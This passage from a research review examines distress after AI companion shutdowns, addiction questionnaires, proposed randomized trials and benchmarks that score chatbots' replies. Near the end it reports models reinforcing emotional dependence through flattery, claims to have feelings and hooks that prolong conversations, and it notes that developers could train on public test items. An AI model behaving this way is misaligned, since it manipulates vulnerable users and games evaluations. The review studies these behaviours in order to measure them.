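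*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has the best before-and-after figures. It lists 30 interruptions, including at least one at each of these four services. The researchers measured the reaction to 19 of them by running text classifiers on 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums, written between 90 days before each interruption and 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for unrelated changes in mood.

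After an average interruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10% and of it expressing stress by 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, although the 95% interval just includes no change. Loneliness and depression showed no clear average rise. The reaction was stronger when the change removed something the relationship depended on, such as the companion itself or romantic conversation. These interruptions raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% compared with milder changes.

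Stress then fell by about 0.4% a day. At that rate, the initial rise would disappear in roughly 15 days, but the estimate of the decline is uncertain. The figures are also for whole forums rather than individuals, so stress can fall because the unhappiest members have left.

### Withdrawal, grief or returning loneliness

At least three processes could produce this distress, and someone who loses a companion may experience more than one. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a paper on mental health apps, allows for both grief and symptoms like those of a behavioral addiction.

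If the distress is withdrawal, new symptoms should peak soon after access stops and then fade, even if nothing replaces the companion. Another warm chatbot should relieve them, much as methadone, a different drug, relieves heroin withdrawal.

Users grieve for a particular companion, so an unfamiliar one should be little comfort, although a faithful copy on another platform might help. Grief can begin when the company announces the closure, before the user loses access. After a human death, most people's grief eases gradually, but about one in ten develop a prolonged form with persistent yearning, according to *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*. Grief for a companion may be less clear-cut. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) notes that users may feel that an update has killed their companion even though they can technically still reach it. *Emotional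 Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, found that people who think the change is reversible keep trying to repair or rescue the companion.

Loneliness that returns when a person loses access to the app is like a patient's original symptoms returning when a drug is stopped. It should rise to its level before the person started using the app and stay there until they find other company, which could be a different chatbot.

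| Explanation | Expected course after access stops | Expected effect of an unfamiliar chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | New symptoms within days, fading over a few weeks | Relieves most of the symptoms |
| Grief | May start at the announcement; eases over weeks or months, longer in a minority | Little relief |
| Returning loneliness | Rises to the level before the app and stays there | Relief for as long as the person uses it |

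A substitute should have the same effect whether users are in withdrawal or their earlier loneliness is returning, so only the time course can separate the two. This makes the lack of a measurement from before first use a serious problem. The predictions are based on analogies with drugs and bereavement, and the timings for companions are guesses.

The reaction to GPT-4o's removal fits grief best. Users still had a fluent chatbot from the same company, and many rejected it as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and did not find that the newer models had lost empathy. If people had mainly needed warm conversation, GPT-5 should have satisfied more of them. The slow decline in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI also looks unlike withdrawal, which should be worst at the start. The fading stress that Do and colleagues found is compatible with withdrawal, but the first shock of bereavement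 also fades.

Slingshot AI withdrew its well-being chatbot, Ash, from the UK in January 2026. Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 393 former users in the following two months for *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*. General-purpose AI had become the main source of support for 27%, while 26% had sought no support. Of all respondents, 42% had felt worse than usual in the month before the survey and 26% had felt better. Among those who had sought no support, 57% had felt worse.

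We would expect this pattern if people's loneliness had returned, but the survey can't establish that it did. People chose whether to find a replacement, and nobody had measured their well-being while they still had Ash. Only 5.3% of the people invited replied, and they had used the app much more than those who didn't. Four of the five researchers were affiliated with Slingshot AI, which has an interest in showing that users missed its product.

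### Trials in which people agree to stop

An abstinence trial avoids several of these problems because researchers randomly choose who stops. In Zhao and colleagues' trial with ChatGPT users, a browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' accounts for messages sent from any device. Relative to the group that stopped for one day, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations during the pause and by 0.16 two weeks afterward. The reduction was greater in people with older accounts but did not depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. The pause had no significant effect on mood.

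These results suggest that people who give up a general chatbot don't typically go through withdrawal or become lonely again. Zhao and colleagues cite similar findings from social media experiments, in which giving up Facebook or Instagram led people to do more offline and improved their well-being.

However, the ChatGPT trial could easily have missed withdrawal in a minority of participants. The main mood surveys came about 3, 7, 10 and 14 days into the pause, so a bad first two days would have had little effect on the results. The comparison group also gave up AI for a day, which would have hidden part of any immediate reaction. Participants did report their mood in short daily surveys, so the data needed to check for an early dip may already exist. To take part, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who would have found it hardest. A fifth of the participants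 had never used AI for social purposes, so they could not have shown withdrawal from a companion.

Among those who finished the trial, 19% of the two-week group used AI at least once during the pause, even though it cost them an $80 bonus. Some may have needed it for work, and the trial did not measure how strongly they felt the urge. A diary could record this. In a small study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten knowledge workers gave up language models for four days and opened an online diary whenever they wanted to use one. However, they had to write at least five entries a day, which could have led them to report urges they would not otherwise have noticed.

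### A randomized pause for companion users

A feasible trial would recruit adults who have talked to the same companion on most days for at least a month, roughly matching the four weeks of exposure in animal studies. It would be better still to recruit people as they sign up, measure their loneliness and wait. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of three groups:

- People in the comparison group keep their companion for now and take their own pause later.
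- People in the pause group lose access for two weeks.
- People in the substitute group lose access for two weeks but can talk to an unfamiliar chatbot of similar warmth, for no longer than they usually spend with their companion.

All participants would complete a short daily report, starting a week before the pause and ending two weeks after it. It would cover mood, loneliness, sleep, irritability, the strongest urge to open the app that day, and how much the person missed that particular companion. Participants could also log urges as they happened, as many or as few as they liked. Promising the comparison group a later pause should reduce dropout without hiding the first day's reaction.

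The operator would keep the companion and its memories intact, and participants would know when they would get it back. This would remove much of the reason for grief, but withdrawal should still occur. If the pause group felt much worse for a few days but recovered before the companion returned, and the substitute group showed no such pattern, withdrawal would be the most likely explanation. If loneliness rose and stayed higher for the whole pause, but the substitute prevented this, that would suggest participants had lost a source of relief. If people mainly missed their own companion and the substitute didn't help, the reaction would be closer to missing a friend. The pause group might also become less lonely, as Zhao and colleagues' participants did.

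The substitute chatbot can itself relieve grief by talking about it, which complicates the test. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that a single session with a chatbot designed to challenge people's beliefs about a breakup produced a lasting drop in distress. The substitute should therefore make ordinary conversation and not counsel people about the companion they are missing, except in an emergency.

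The trial would need about 174 people per group (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. If 20% drop out, it would need to recruit about 220 per group, or about 650 across three groups. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.10 in the ChatGPT trial would take nearly 1,600 per group, although repeated daily reports would reduce that number. The researchers should also define a severe reaction before the trial starts and compare how many people in each group have one.

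Participants should be free to resume using the companion at any time without losing pay. This protects them, and the time until they resume is also a useful measure of how hard they find it to stop. The researchers should exclude minors and anyone with recent suicidal thoughts or psychosis. *AI-DICE* warns that losing an AI may be especially risky for people with delusional attachments. A clinician should review the daily reports and call anyone who deteriorates, and an independent monitor should be able to end the trial. Advance notice would also help, since in an experiment that Do and colleagues describe, warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, particularly among the more attached.

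These safeguards would make the trial milder than a real shutdown and leave out the people most at risk. To study those people, researchers will still have to rely on interruptions that companies or governments impose. One occurred in China on July 15, 2026, when rules against services that encourage emotional dependence took effect. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion features that day, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to another app. Comparing the two groups of users could show whether a gradual ending does less harm, if someone measured how they were doing beforehand.

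## Questionnaires for compulsive use and the dispute over calling it addiction

A laboratory test of an AI companion is useful only if it predicts something that later happens to users. Shram and colleagues could compare liking scores with reports of abuse made after the drugs went on sale. For companions, the natural outcome to predict is the share of regular users who develop compulsive use within, say, a year. But no official diagnosis covers compulsive use of companions, so researchers have relied on questionnaires, many adapted from earlier ones about smartphones or social media. Some psychologists doubt that these questionnaires measure a disorder.

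### Criteria from gambling and gaming

Many of the questionnaires follow a model by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, in which a behavioral addiction has six components. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, describe them roughly as follows:

- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behavior.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel.
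- Tolerance: they need more of it to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: they feel bad when they have to stop or cut down.
- Conflict: it interferes with other parts of their life.
- Relapse: they try to cut down and fail.

Under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, a diagnosis of gambling disorder requires meeting at least four of nine criteria within a year. Five of the criteria resemble Griffiths's components: betting larger sums for the same excitement, restlessness when cutting down, failed attempts to stop, preoccupation, and gambling to escape distress. The other four are chasing losses, lying about gambling, putting a job or relationship at risk, and relying on other people for money.

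The DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more study. To qualify, a person must meet five of nine criteria, and the gaming must cause significant impairment or distress. A questionnaire that only counted criteria could miss the impairment or distress requirement. It might then flag a teenager who thinks about a game constantly, wants to play more and more, plays to forget a bad day, gets irritable without it and hides it from his parents, even if he does his homework and could stop.

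The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, includes both gambling and gaming disorder and uses a shorter list of criteria. The person has impaired control over the activity, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily life, and continues despite negative consequences, normally for at least a year. A diagnosis requires neither tolerance nor withdrawal. This is the better model for companions because it concentrates on impaired control and harm.

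### What the chatbot questionnaires ask

Vasiliu's *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), a review by a psychiatrist, describes at least seven questionnaires. One, the six-item PUCAI-6, covers preoccupation, loss of control, mood, tolerance, withdrawal and conflict, a list close to Griffiths's. Another derives from a scale for addiction to the Chinese app WeChat. The items in *How AI Companionship Develops* come from a Facebook addiction scale.

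Small differences in wording can change what an item measures. In that study, the item for tolerance describes "an urge to use my AI companion more and more". A person could feel this urge because they are growing fonder of the companion, without having developed tolerance. The items in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) are more concrete. One describes opening a chatbot "even when I had no initial intention to use one", which is fairly close to impaired control. Another covers lost sleep, which is a harm.

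Researchers also use terms differently. *Frictionless Love* (2026), which looks for signs of addiction in posts about AI companions, uses the label "dependency" for what Griffiths calls tolerance. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers often use "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. Some of the studies were about emotional bonds, while others were about students who let AI do their thinking. More than half of the samples were college or university students, and most of the studies surveyed people only once.

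Researchers have mainly validated the scales by testing their structure and reliability. For the 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS), they tested 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found that the items grouped together as intended, that people answered them consistently, and that scores were similar when people retook the test. Higher scores were also associated with more time on ChatGPT and more depression. These are reasonable first checks, but a questionnaire could pass the first three without measuring compulsive use.

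A stronger check would compare the questionnaire scores with interviews by clinicians who had not seen the scores. Vasiliu found no such evidence and warns of circular reasoning. If researchers base the questions on addiction criteria, people with high scores will look addicted by definition.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The PCUS was one of the main measures in a four-week randomized trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The trial enrolled 2,539 American adults, and 981 completed it. Pat Pataranutaporn, who co-wrote the essay on "addictive intelligence", was one of the researchers.

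Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

Each week, participants answered questions about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers took the dependence questions from the "craving" part of a scale about relationships between people and reworded them for chatbots. These questions covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The PCUS covered excessive and compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

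Scores were low after the first week. Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, and problematic use averaged 1.20 on a scale that also starts at 1. People spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours a night.

#### Results by mode

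People assigned to the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. At equal amounts of use, however, emotional dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text and 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice, and problematic use was 0.03 to 0.04 points lower with either voice. These differences are statistically significant but tiny. With heavier use the advantages faded, and the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use than text.

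This seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a warm AI produced more separation distress than a cool one. But text was not a cold condition in this trial, since an automated classifier rated 47% of ChatGPT's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The trial compared three products that differed in more than warmth.

The engaging voice led people to talk for longer. If longer conversations increase dependence, comparing the voices "at equal amounts of use" removes part of the engaging voice's effect. A regulator would want the total effect of giving people one product rather than another. The first measurement of dependence also came after a week of use, so the analysis treated any effect from that week as part of the starting point. The groups could also have become less comparable because 61% of people dropped out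 or broke the study's rules.

#### Results by time

The result that drew more attention was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, emotional dependence was 0.10 points higher and problematic use 0.04 higher, after adjusting for earlier scores.

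The researchers did not randomly assign the extra minutes, so this part of the trial is correlational. Longer use may have made people more dependent, growing dependence may have led them to use the chatbot longer, or a bad month may have caused both. Testing these explanations would require a trial that caps the time of randomly chosen participants or pays them to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the month, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the holidays or the season could explain the drop.

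### What ChatGPT's usage records add

A study of ordinary users accompanied the trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without staff reading them, to look for signs such as affection, loneliness and dependence. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

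In a survey with 4,076 replies, the two groups answered in broadly similar ways. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. The conversations differed more. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly wrote or spoke English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, some in more than half of their conversations.

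The researchers followed these users for up to three months. Emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased in a small group. The researchers could not tell from the records whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives caused the increase. Affectionate language is also not evidence of compulsive use, because a transcript, like an app log, rarely shows what the user intended.

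### Estimates from 0.15% to 76%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer put the number at 1.2 million people. OpenAI looked for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Its estimate includes people who merely sound attached, but leaves out anyone whose messages don't reveal the problem. The share would presumably be higher over a year than in one week.

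Reviews published in 2026 report much higher figures from questionnaires. Vasiliu describes studies of Chinese adolescents and Zimbabwean undergraduates, and *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* gives a figure for Chinese university students. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* gives the highest figure.

| People studied | What researchers counted | Share |
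|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in one week | Possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| 1,004 Chinese university students | "Heavy" dependence | 8.3% |
| Chinese adolescents, first survey (5,057) | AI dependence | 17.1% |
| The same program a semester later (3,843) | AI dependence | 24.2% |
| 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates | Addictive patterns of use | 32.7% |
| About 1,000 chatbot users | "Light to moderate" dependence | 76% |

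The figures of 8.3% and 76% may come from the same survey, since both reviews cite a study by Zhang and colleagues with about 1,000 participants. If so, most of the difference comes from the cutoffs the researchers chose. None of these figures is a usable estimate of how many companion users have lost control, because the questionnaires differ and the student surveys mostly concern general AI use.

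The adolescent study is more informative about causes because it surveyed people twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Using AI to escape bad feelings or for company mediated the link, while using it for fun or schoolwork did not. These results support the idea that troubled teenagers turn to AI more than the idea that AI causes their troubles, although one semester may be too short for harm to appear.

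### The case against calling it addiction

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that new technologies often cause alarm and that psychologists have made the mistake of describing heavy use as an illness before. In their view, calling a behavior addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment (no longer managing work, studies or relationships properly). They found no such evidence for ChatGPT and warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

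Their criticism of the scales is convincing. Someone who has just fallen in love thinks about the other person all day (salience), feels better in their company (mood modification), wants more and more of it (something like tolerance) and is miserable when they are apart (withdrawal). A novelist in the middle of a book might score almost as high. Only conflict and relapse clearly point to a problem, so a scale that adds up all six components can give an enthusiast the same total as someone who has repeatedly failed to stop. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises similar doubts about using a single total score to identify problematic social media users.

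People also use the language of addiction loosely. In *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, one student says of ChatGPT, "I completely depend on it", and others describe its help with emails and homework in similar terms. To Vima reports an experiment in which researchers encouraged some of 824 adults to think of frequent Instagram use as addictive. Most readily accepted the description, even without real symptoms. Putting the word "addiction" in a questionnaire's title may likewise make people more likely to describe their use as addictive.

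A person's answers may also reflect the person more than the product. *How AI Companionship Develops* surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI. Of these, 110 then chatted once a week with a plain chatbot instructed mainly to listen and respond. Their ratings of their own companion strongly predicted their ratings of the new chatbot, and the two sets of ratings converged from the third week.

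This could mean that bonds form quickly, in which case a laboratory could study them in under a month, or that some people give high ratings to any chatbot. Only 84 people remained by the fourth week, and those who disliked the chatbot were probably more likely to leave. This is another reason to assign people to products at random, because a companion that attracts people who become attached easily would otherwise look more addictive than it is.

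### The reply from patients and users

Some people do describe impaired control and harm. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and avoid romantic themes, and he improved over the next ten days. The case shows that the problem can require treatment even at fairly modest hours of use, but a single patient can't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot was the main cause.

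Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Among the 197 entries with reported symptoms, 55% included salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. Some users deleted an app, reinstalled it and deleted it again, which is hard to explain as enthusiasm. Tolerance, the remaining component in Griffiths's model, is not in the table of symptoms. Immersive role-play with fictional characters was more common than attachment to a companion (125 cases against 86), so a scale that covered only emotional bonds could miss the larger group.

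Teenagers give similar accounts. Namvarpour and colleagues, whose work Shen and colleagues cite, studied Character.AI forum posts by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using Character.AI for emotional support or creative writing, and some became overly attached. The posts can't show how common this is, because people who have no trouble stopping seldom write about it. They are the kind of evidence that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues found missing, but they are weak evidence because no clinician examined the users.

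*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) uses a stricter definition than most of the questionnaires. Use counted as compulsive only if the person had impaired control and also either put it before other activities or continued despite recognizing the harm. Among 185 reports of harm, 24 (13%) met this definition. The share was 21% when people wrote about themselves and 4% when they wrote about someone else. Relatives may see the hours someone spends with a chatbot but not their attempts to stop, which is a good reason to ask users directly.

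Supporters of the label also point to gambling. The American Psychiatric Association first listed pathological gambling in 1980, as a disorder of impulse control, and moved it to the same chapter as drug addictions only in 2013. So an addiction doesn't require a drug, and a lack of official recognition today doesn't rule one out. *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China* describes AI addiction as an emerging type of behavioral addiction. But the precedent shows only that a behavior can qualify as an addiction. Gambling qualified after decades of research on patients, many of whom had lost their savings or marriages.

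The two sides disagree less than their dispute over the word "addiction" suggests. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues ask for evidence of impaired control and impairment, and the best accounts from users describe both. Researchers do not yet know how many people are affected or whether the chatbot caused their difficulties. Vasiliu takes the sensible position that there is a spectrum of problematic use but not yet an established disorder. A regulator could measure failed attempts to stop and the resulting harm without waiting for psychiatrists to agree on a label.

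### Why most positive results could be wrong

Even a good questionnaire can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the problem is rare. Suppose that 1% of a companion's users are truly impaired. The questionnaire has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 90% of the impaired users, and 90% specificity, so it correctly clears 90% of everyone else. No chatbot scale has been shown to be this accurate. Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

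| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged, or 1 in 12, are impaired. The rest are false positives, because 10% of a large healthy group is much more than 90% of a small impaired one. If only 0.15% of users were impaired, as in OpenAI's estimate for attachment, about 1 in 75 of the people flagged would be impaired. OpenAI makes the same point about its own detection system, which has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

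The calculation also casts doubt on the survey figures. A researcher using this questionnaire would report that 10.8% of users had a problem when the true figure was 1%, and 10% when it was zero.

Specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% for half of the flagged users to be impaired. A second test would also help. If clinicians interviewed all 1,080 flagged users, and the interviews were as accurate as the questionnaire and their errors were independent of it, they would confirm 81 of the impaired users and wrongly confirm 99 others, so 45% of the confirmed cases would be correct. A second questionnaire would probably help less, because someone who exaggerates on one is likely to exaggerate on the other.

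### Using the scales as legal triggers

The harm from false positives depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the app only asks whether they would like to set a bedtime limit, 990 unnecessary questions do little harm. If it locks them out, 11 of every 12 people who lose their companion were not impaired, and some of them may have relied on it for comfort. Users would soon learn which answers to avoid. A law that requires companies to detect dependence should therefore not treat a questionnaire score as a finding about an individual. A high score could justify an offer of help or a conversation with a clinician, but not a compulsory restriction on an adult.

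The scales are more useful for comparing products in a randomized trial, as with Kirk and colleagues' "number needed to harm", because false positives affect every group about equally. But an inaccurate scale makes real differences hard to detect. If one companion impairs 1% of its users and another impairs 2%, a questionnaire with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag 10.8% and 11.6%. A trial would need about 24,000 people per product to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, compared with about 2,300 if the measure were perfect.

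Before a regulator sets any threshold, researchers should therefore test a short scale against clinical interviews. Its questions should cover events in the past month, such as how often the person tried to stop and failed, and what harm resulted. A random sample of 1,000 users might include only ten who are impaired, so researchers should interview a large share of the high scorers. They should also interview some low scorers to find impaired people whom the scale misses.

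## Designing a companion trial on the model of a drug study

A scale that agreed with clinical interviews would give researchers something to measure in a trial of AI companions, but they would still have to decide what to give people, what to compare it with and whom to recruit. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have put a companion through a complete set of drug-style tests. Kirk and colleagues came closest, with random assignment, several doses and a month of repeated exposure, but they had no positive control, did not let participants use the AI whenever they liked, and did not follow them after the AI was taken away.

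### Choosing a dose

Minutes of conversation would be a poor choice of dose for a companion trial. In a drug study, the experimenter decides how much each volunteer takes, but a companion trial tests whether users can stick to their own decisions about how long to talk. If the researchers fixed everyone at 20 minutes a day, they could not observe whether users do this.

The number of times a person opens the app has the same drawback when used as a dose, but it is worth recording as an outcome. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), which asked young adults about their own dependence on chatbots, suggests that how often they use a chatbot and how their behavior changes over time may indicate dependence better than session length. Because this evidence is self-reported, it supports logging both frequency and session length rather than dropping one.

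The strength of relationship-seeking is a better dose because it is a property of the product and the experimenter can set it. However, a steering dose of 1 refers to one vector in one model, so it has no meaning for Replika. Kirk and colleagues' ten-point rating of relationship-seeking also works for other companies' models. One unit of steering raised their own model's rating by about 2.4 points. A regulator could define doses in rating points if everyone used the same prompts and the same judge.

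A trial could also test traits other than warmth. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests several, such as seeming anxious about being left, making users feel protective, and offering a relationship with no natural end. Some Replika users say they feel guilty about leaving their companion idle. The links between these traits and harm are hypotheses, but a trial could test them, for example by randomly giving half the users a companion that says it will miss them and the other half one that just says goodnight. One trial can test several traits, with each participant counting toward every comparison, as Kirk and colleagues' trial did with warmth, topic and memory.

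Drug studies include doses above the medical one because researchers assume a higher dose will reveal any problem more clearly. This assumption doesn't hold for companion warmth. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a trial that tested only the most affectionate setting could miss the product's strongest effect.

### Comparison products

People would stop using an inert chatbot within a day, so the workable substitute for a placebo is the companion's own model with less warmth. This version would be as fluent and quick as the companion and have the same memory, but it would use no endearments, tell no stories about itself and never invite the user back. Any difference between users of the two versions would then come from the features that make the product a companion.

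Comparing the companion with a plain assistant cannot show the companion's total risk, because people may lose control of their use of the assistant too. The researchers could add a waiting-list group that gets no new AI for the first three months. This would show whether either product leaves people lonelier than they would otherwise have been, but not whether they can control their use of it.

A positive control is harder to find. Gambling machines are the strongest candidate for a product that causes compulsive use, but no ethics board would let researchers give three months of gambling to people who do not gamble. Drug studies avoid this problem because their volunteers already take the control drug for pleasure. Social media is a more practical choice. Allcott and colleagues found measurable self-control problems with it, and most adults already use it, so researchers would not have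 to assign it. They could ask every participant to plan their weekly time on a video or social feed they already use, then check whether the trial's measures detect failures to keep to the plan. This would test the measures, but it would not be a randomized comparison, because participants chose the feed themselves and may have had years to form the habit.

Researchers also need a constant reference for comparing results across trials. They could build a companion on an openly available model, set it to the moderate warmth that produced the most attachment, and keep it unchanged. Every trial would include it, much as tobacco studies include familiar products. Nobody has shown that such a companion causes compulsive use, so researchers could conclude only that a product matching it was no worse than the reference, not that it was safe.

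### Blinding and carryover

Participants will know roughly which kind of AI they have been given. When Kirk and colleagues asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose AI had a memory answered 84 out of 100 on average, and those whose AI had none answered 33. On a scale from "tool" to "friend", people with a warm AI placed it 14 points closer to "friend" than people with a cool one did. This second difference is a sign that people noticed the warmth, but it is also part of the warmth's effect. An AI whose warmth went unnoticed would hardly be a companion, so full blinding is impossible in principle.

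Researchers can reduce bias by giving every version the same neutral name, keeping participants from learning how the other versions differ, and avoiding the word "addiction" in everything participants read. The clinicians who interview participants and the statisticians who analyze the results should not know which version each participant used. A neutral name may lead the trial to underestimate a commercial companion's pull, since part of that pull may come from its brand and advertising.

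Carryover between treatments requires a bigger change to the design. Human abuse potential studies use a crossover, in which each participant receives every treatment in turn. This works only if each treatment has worn off before the next begins, and a relationship doesn't wear off in a week or two. Someone who moves to a plain assistant after a month with a companion will judge the assistant as a replacement for the companion. Deleting the product's memory won't prevent this, because the user will still remember the relationship.

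Some carryover also occurs in the model. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) simulated users who sent equally personal messages after different conversation histories. The replies could differ depending on what the user had confided earlier, especially in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of a situation. After four turns of shallow talk, these differences had shrunk, but most were still detectable. Sending a single message to a fresh copy of a companion therefore doesn't quite test the product that a user experiences after confiding in it all evening.

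Each participant should therefore get only one product, which makes the trial more expensive because it needs more people. If participants' scores on two products have a correlation of 0.5, a trial with separate groups needs four times as many people as a crossover to measure the difference between the products equally precisely.

### Who should take part

Drug studies recruit experienced recreational users and exclude anyone who is dependent. The closest equivalent for a companion trial would be people who have used AI companions for a year and could stop without difficulty. They would be easy to recruit but unsuitable. Most would have a favorite companion and compare every other product with it. The trial would also exclude people who had lost control of their use, and people who disliked companions would already have quit, so it would mainly measure the product's effect on the people it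 is least likely to harm.

By contrast, Kirk and colleagues recruited UK adults to match the census. Before the trials, they sorted people by their attitudes to human-like AI and classed 44% as sceptics. Many sceptics would presumably never install a companion, so an average that includes them is a weak guide to the people who do.

The best place to recruit participants is probably a companion app's sign-up page, where researchers could measure people's loneliness before their first conversation. Recruiting there also makes the trial easier to justify, because it would give a companion only to people who were about to get one anyway. The plain-assistant and waiting-list groups would get less than they had planned. But people on the waiting list could download a rival app, so researchers would have to ask participants whether they used other companions and, with consent, check their phones.

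The people most at risk may be lonely, young or unwell, and each group needs a different answer:

- Lonely adults should take part, in large enough numbers for a separate analysis. They are among the product's main customers, and a result that left them out would be of little use.
- Adults aged 18 to 24 should take part too. But it would be hard to justify assigning a 14-year-old to a companion to see whether she loses control of it. For minors, researchers will have to rely on tests of the models and on natural experiments such as age limits.
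- People with current suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania should not take part. People with milder depression or anxiety should, under a clinician's supervision, because these conditions predicted later AI dependence in the survey of Chinese adolescents.

Results from such a trial would probably understate the risk to the groups it excluded, so the regulator should require the company to name those groups whenever it cites the results.

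### Screening models before testing people

A trial like this takes months, so developers need a quicker test to run first, just as drug companies use receptor screens and rats before human trials. Several groups now score models for replies that are likely to encourage attachment. Their tests differ mainly in where the user's messages come from.

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship to draw up a list of behaviors, such as naming the AI or preferring it to people. They had three language models turn 31 of these behaviors into 368 messages, which they sent to four models. Another model judged whether each reply reinforced companionship or set a boundary, for example by pointing the user to other people. All four models reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. The researchers were most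 concerned that boundaries tended to weaken as users seemed more vulnerable. They found the same overall pattern with newer models, including GPT5-mini, in the version they published at a 2026 conference.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, used messages that people had really sent to ChatGPT and agreed to share. They kept 322 and had AI models rewrite others, for a total of 969. They then checked the replies against a design code that forbids, among other things, flattery, claims to have feelings, posing as a substitute for human company, and hooks that prolong a conversation. Across 26 models, the latest results include some large improvements:

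| Model | Release | Checks violated |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 19 months before Grok-4.7 | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |

Models from DeepSeek and Qwen remained at around 60%. Developers can train on public test messages, so the researchers also kept 229 longer conversations secret. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best on these, which suggests that they had not merely learned the public test. But Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place on opening messages to 14th of 16 models on the longer ones, so a good first reply is only a rough guide to the rest of the conversation.

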